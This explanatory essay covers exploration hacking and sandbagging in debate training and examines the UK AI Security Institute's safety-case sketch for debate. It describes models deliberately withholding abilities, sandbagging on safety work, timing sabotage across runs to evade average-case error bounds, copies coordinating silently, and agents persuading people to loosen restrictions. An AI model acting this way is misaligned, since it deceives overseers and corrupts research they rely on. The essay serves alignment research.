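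Even so, a mediocre example may make better answers more likely to appear. Suppose the best available engineer can manage only a 6x rewrite, and training on it raises the model's chance of producing the 10x rewrite from one in a million to one in a thousand per attempt. The chance of seeing the 10x rewrite at least once in 16,000 attempts then rises from 1.6% to near certainty, and reinforcement learning can reward it when it appears. Greenblatt and colleagues found that combining intermediate examples with reinforcement learning often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. But this works only if the examples make the 10x rewrite more likely, rather than just teaching the model to write 6x ones.

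The other option is to train on tasks that people can do and hope that the improvement carries over. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a model that held back on many tasks improved on most of them after training on an example from just one. Like the debaters with health questions, the model that held back only on the security test could learn on one task without improving on the one where it was holding back. Training on an example from a reasoning benchmark raised its score there by 7 points but did not change its security score.

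Redwood Research suggests training debaters to point out flaws that people have planted in an argument. The developer knows where each flaw is, so a debater can't withhold it without losing reward. This might not reveal flaws that people can't find, because a debater could learn to report human-level mistakes and keep quiet about subtler ones. But the debater would have to tell the two kinds apart very well. If it withheld a planted flaw because it mistook it for one that nobody would notice, the developer could train it on the right answer, and that training might also teach it to report flaws that people can't find.

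Redwood Research calls this spread a cascade and is cautious about judging how likely it is. It considers the experiments with password-locked models some evidence against a rapid cascade, because reinforcement learning recovered hidden abilities reasonably fast but not extremely fast. But those models probably didn't understand that they were holding back, and a model that did might respond differently.

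A developer could also train several different models on the best answer that any of them finds. If one model writes the 10x rewrite once in a million attempts and another once in a thousand, the second will almost certainly produce an example within 16,000 attempts. This method could draw out abilities that no person has, as long as the models don't all withhold the same things. It fails if only one of the models can write the program.

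### Evidence on current models

Researchers trained the models in these experiments to hold back, so the results don't show how often a model would do it unprompted. Jang and colleagues looked for signs of holding back in frontier models that had no such training. Given enough information about their training, the models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration. They did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when the prompt supplied it. Jang and colleagues concluded that the models were limited by how inclined they were to act on such a plan, not by their ability to reason about one.

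Developers' own reports give some reassurance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". However, a model that withheld answers without leaving any sign of it would also show nothing concerning.

OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the most capable model it has broadly deployed. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The warning also applies to tests of how well OpenAI can monitor the model, since a misaligned model could distort the results by underperforming.

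Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and says he is "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. This is one researcher's suspicion rather than a measured result, and OpenAI's extensive evaluations suggest that Astra is better aligned than earlier models. OpenAI says it relies mainly on the model's underlying alignment to avoid harm, with monitoring of its reasoning as an additional layer. This approach in effect depends on the model behaving like an honest prover.

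Redwood Research proposes a check that bears directly on Williams's worry, in which a developer gives a model the same research task twice, presented once as safety work and once as work on making models more capable, and compares the results. A large difference would be a strong sign that the model was holding back on one of them. Equal results would be weaker evidence that it wasn't holding back, because it might be doing so on both.

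## The UK AI Security Institute's safety case for debate

The theorems about debate describe what good players can achieve, but the training experiments show that a model may not become a good player. A developer who wants to use a particular model therefore needs a safety case that covers both the theory and the training. In safety engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

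In May 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, outlined a safety case for debate. They call it a sketch because many of its details are hypothetical and some of the evidence doesn't exist yet. They wrote it to find out which evidence is missing.

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI tend to rest on the developer's failure to find anything wrong with the finished system, whereas aerospace engineers rely on decisions they made throughout a system's development. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most, since its main evidence is a theory of how training shapes the model.

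### The four claims

In the sketch, a company uses a model for AI research. One copy answers developers' questions and can't run code. Another copy works in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, let it run experiments for about 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper that would have taken people one or two weeks to produce. They then reset the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for instance by faking data.

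The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the model to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. While the company uses the model, its error rate stays below a slightly higher figure, $\varepsilon$, because the company keeps training it.
4. In this setting, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

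At a global equilibrium, neither debater could gain by switching to any other policy, whereas a local equilibrium only rules out gains from small changes. When rewards level off, a developer has evidence of a local equilibrium, but it may not be global. Rewards would also level off for a model that had settled on 4x rewrites and never tried a 10x one. UK AISI considers exploration hacking the main reason why a local equilibrium might not be a global one, though it admits that this is "mostly a hunch". The first claim needs an exploration guarantee to rule out exploration hacking, but nobody knows how to get a robust one, which UK AISI calls "a major gap".

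The second claim involves soundness and completeness. Nobody can check the model's answers directly, so UK AISI compares them with those of an imaginary procedure, $M$, that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge to evaluate each end point. A single debate follows one path and consults the judge once. The claim holds if the model's answers at equilibrium match those of a slightly perturbed $M$ and those answers are mostly true.

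The soundness and completeness theorems for prover-estimator debate support the first of these conditions, because together they imply that Alice, the prover, is mostly right at equilibrium. But they don't show that training has produced such an Alice, or a Bob good enough to expose her wrong answers, so the safety case needs the first claim.

The theorems also don't establish that $M$ itself finds the truth. Human judges may share a bias, and people may know some truths only from long experience, without an argument that a debater could break into steps. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim looks fine but the whole argument fails. Prover-estimator debate can't catch this trick, though cross-examination can. UK AISI expects reliable human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

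For the third claim, the company relies on online training, meaning that training continues while the model works. Debates assess every answer and action, and the company updates the model after every $k$ of them, using the same rewards as before. Let $u$ be the most harm that one decision can do, and $T$ the number of decisions. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss is then at most on the order of

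$$u\,k\sqrt{T} + u\,\varepsilon' T .$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the loss per decision, which is $uk/\sqrt{T} + u\varepsilon'$, ignoring constant factors. If $k$ is 10, $\varepsilon'$ is 1% and the model has made a million decisions, each term is $0.01u$. More decisions shrink the first term but not the second, so online training can't remove the errors that remain at equilibrium.

The fourth claim is therefore that the setting is low-stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can't do much damage. UK AISI assumes that sabotaging a paper takes at least $Z$ bad actions and argues that the agent can't take that many in one run. As a further check, a version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

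### If the model holds back during training

According to UK AISI, the error bound applies only "as long as the model does not deliberately underperform during training". If it does, the first claim is false, and the other three are not enough to support the safety case.

Suppose Bob knows a counterargument that would expose a false claim but never uses it. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the debate can then reach a wrong conclusion even if every policy that maximises reward is safe. That safety claim describes an equilibrium, which training did not reach in this case.

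The third claim then has no known error rate to maintain, and online training can't be expected to provide one. It uses the same on-policy method and rewards, so if Bob withheld the counterargument before, he can keep withholding it. Alice could also start using a false argument that she never tried in training, if she expects Bob not to refute it.

The fourth claim no longer has the figure its calculation depends on. Repeating the checks may not help either. If each check independently has a 10% chance of missing a false statement, five checks would all miss it only once in 100,000 times. But if the checker deliberately withholds the same objection each time, the statement passes all five. UK AISI's plan therefore requires an exploration guarantee for the checker as well.

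A model can also withhold information without making any error that counts under these claims. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described a model that gives reasonable answers throughout a project while systematically hiding a research direction it knows about. If the debates are only about whether each answer is true, the model's error rate could be zero. UK AISI suggests debating broader questions, such as whether an action is the right next step or whether a paper is informative. This would give an opponent that knew of the hidden direction and was trying to win a reason to mention it.

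### Six routes to an exploration guarantee

The sketch lists six early ideas for showing that a model isn't forgoing high rewards. In a forum version, UK AISI adds that it strongly expects new white-box techniques, which examine a model's internals, to be necessary.

**Predicting the gains from exploration.** A developer could train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. If it predicted large gains for a model stuck at 4x, the developer would know to keep exploring. The predictor would have to be trained on past runs in which exploration increased reward, so it might miss an ability that no earlier model had shown. If it were trained on models that were holding back, its predictions would be too low.

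**Sampling from a trusted model.** In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model makes $n$ attempts and the developer keeps the best. Suppose a trusted model produces the 10x rewrite within a few thousand attempts. If the model in training still submits only 4x rewrites after a long run, it is probably missing something it could have learned. But a trusted model is likely to be weaker than the one in training. If its best rewrite is 6x, the test can't show whether a stronger model that stops at 6x could do better. The test gives only a lower bound on the best the stronger model could do, and the bound becomes less useful as the difference in ability grows.

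Researchers could use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to build a formal explanation of why its rewards levelled off during training. Even if the explanation fell short of a proof, it might show whether the model had reached equilibrium or was avoiding part of the debate game. This would be more direct than any behavioural test. However, according to UK AISI's research agenda, it is unclear whether interpretability will scale far enough to explain advanced models. An incomplete explanation could also leave out the mechanism that makes the model hold back.

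**Analysing the weights.** Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of how the shape of a model's loss as a function of its weights affects what the model learns. UK AISI hopes to use it to find extra training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward, which would suggest that the model had been avoiding something. Pfau describes a related test that perturbs the weights and checks whether performance holds up. Such tests could reveal an ability that a small change would bring out, but might miss one that needs a larger change. In April 2025, Pfau said the field was "pretty far from such results".

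There has been some progress since then. *Patterning* (2026) uses measurements called susceptibilities to connect training data with structure inside a model. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends singular learning theory to deep reinforcement learning. It describes learning as a trade-off between regret, which is the reward a policy misses, and the policy's complexity. In simplified form, after $n$ units of experience the theory favours the policy with the lowest value of

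$$nR + \lambda \ln n ,$$

where $R$ is regret and $\lambda$ measures complexity. Compare a simple policy with $R = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 5$ to a perfect one with $R = 0$ and $\lambda = 20$. The simple policy comes out ahead until $n$ reaches about 14,000. A model could therefore settle for 4x rewrites in a short training run without intending to hold anything back. The theory concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, and the experiments used a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares, so it is still far from a guarantee for a language model.

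Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to hold back, so that they can test ways of detecting or correcting the behaviour. If a method worked on many different model organisms, a developer would have some reason to trust it on a new model. Jang and colleagues built such models in 2026, including some that resisted training on coding tasks related to AI research, the kind of work this safety case covers. The researchers could detect these models by monitoring their reasoning or actions, or by adding noise to their weights. However, a model that learned to hold back on its own might do so more subtly than one trained to do it.

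A developer could stop training Alice and continue to train Bob against her. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. In prover-estimator debate with $\rho = 2$ and three splits, for example, a stable argument guarantees Alice a reward of at least 1/16, but if she never challenges Bob, he can learn to reject every answer and reduce her reward to zero.

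A fall in reward doesn't prove that Alice was holding back. An honest Alice can earn 1/8 against a Bob who wrongly rejects her answers, and her reward may drop to 1/16 as he improves. The more serious weakness is that Bob may be holding back too. If he never tries the attack that would expose Alice, her reward stays up and she passes the test. She would also pass if she defended a true claim with her 4x rewrite and withheld the 10x one.

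Another proposal is to search for "bad contexts", meaning similar inputs on which the model would answer differently. If a slight rewording made Bob give the missing counterargument, the developer would know that Bob was able to produce it. However, Pfau expects that searching for such inputs efficiently will require access to the model's internals.

UK AISI also funds further research through the Alignment Project, a programme it launched in July 2025. The programme's research priorities still list the predictor, best-of-$n$ sampling and the frozen opponent as open problems. They also include the question of whether changes to the training algorithm, such as a bonus for more varied behaviour, could prevent exploration hacking. In early 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants and put total funding at £27 million. One funded project,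 led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, aims to make it easier to predict which solution a training algorithm will reach. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an exploration guarantee for a large language model.

### Is forgone reward easier to define than scheming?

UK AISI is still optimistic about this approach because it doesn't require a definition of scheming, which is hard to pin down. A developer who mostly trusts the reward only has to show that the model isn't forgoing much of it. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy $\pi$, and $\Pi$ for the policies that the model could reach with more training. One way to write the forgone reward is

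$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{model}}) .$$

This number doesn't depend on the model's motives, so the same test would cover a model that deliberately hides its 10x rewrite and one that never thought to look for it. This is an advantage because a developer can't easily observe intent. But calculating the number requires knowing the best policy in $\Pi$, and hence the model's ceiling.

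A commenter on the forum version argued that this makes the problem almost as hard as getting a model to reveal anything it knows. Suppose the model knows a password of 12 random lowercase letters, which the developer can check but can't guess because there are about $10^{17}$ possibilities. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the model forgoes exactly 1 point by keeping the password secret. The forgone reward is well defined, but the developer can't find the better policy by trial and error. A guarantee that covered every case would have to make the model reveal the password.

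This objection is convincing against a universal guarantee, but a developer might need much less for a particular deployment. The commenter thought that handling some cases at some levels of ability was very doable. The commenter also said that debaters will probably keep improving with more training, so the developer would have to decide when they were good enough, even if neither debater was deliberately holding back.

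A model can also serve its own purposes without forgoing any reward. Jang and colleagues describe a form of exploration hacking in which the model steers training towards a policy that scores about as well as the intended one but suits its own preferences. On the speed-up task, the model might always choose one of two equally fast programs because that program has a weakness the tests don't cover. An exploration guarantee would still be met, since both programs earn the same reward. UK AISI treats this as a separate problem, which it calls unexploitable search. It hopes to make a model choose unpredictably among good solutions, so that the model can't use the choice for its own ends. The most direct method is to train for the greatest possible variety among the best answers, but Pfau considers this impractical for language and code.

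### Failures that the model chooses

Even with an exploration guarantee, the model would still make some errors. UK AISI argues that a low-stakes setting can tolerate them, and cautiously assumes that each error does as much harm as possible. But the harm also depends on how the errors are distributed. UK AISI's research agenda notes that standard learning theory treats failures as random, whereas in the worst case for safety, an advanced model controls when it fails.

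For example, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, its error rate is 1%, and sabotaging a paper takes 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, a run has 10 bad actions on average, and the chance of 30 or more is about 2 in 10 million. Over 100 runs, the chance that even one paper is sabotaged is about 1 in 50,000.

If the agent can choose when to make errors, it could take 30 bad actions in each of 33 runs and none in the other 67. That is 990 bad actions out of 100,000, so the average error rate would still be just under 1%, but the agent would have sabotaged a third of the papers.

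Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for separate runs to coordinate, but copies of the agent may not need to communicate to do so. Each copy could sabotage only questions about a certain topic, such as how to monitor AI models, because it can recognise the topic from the question. UK AISI acknowledges that separate runs might coordinate simply because they use the same system.

Online training would discourage this if the debates caught the bad actions. But the errors that matter most here are the ones the debates miss, and the model earns full reward for those. A bound on errors in every run would be much safer than a bound on the average, but harder to prove. If the company could show that even 1,000 bad actions couldn't sabotage a paper, it wouldn't need the error bound.

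The argument fails altogether in high-stakes settings, where one bad action may be enough to cause serious harm. At an error rate of 1%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions will almost certainly make at least one error, even if its errors are random. UK AISI suggests having the model propose many candidate actions, and debating them before it carries any out, but doesn't expect this to solve the problem completely. It also thinks the errors that human judges miss may tend to be minor. That might be true of unintentional errors, but a model trying to cause harm would look for serious errors that judges miss.

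In a forum reply, the authors conceded that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch. They gave as a further reason that the company might not maintain the planned setup. The agent could persuade people to relax the restrictions, or interfere with the online training inside the datacentre.
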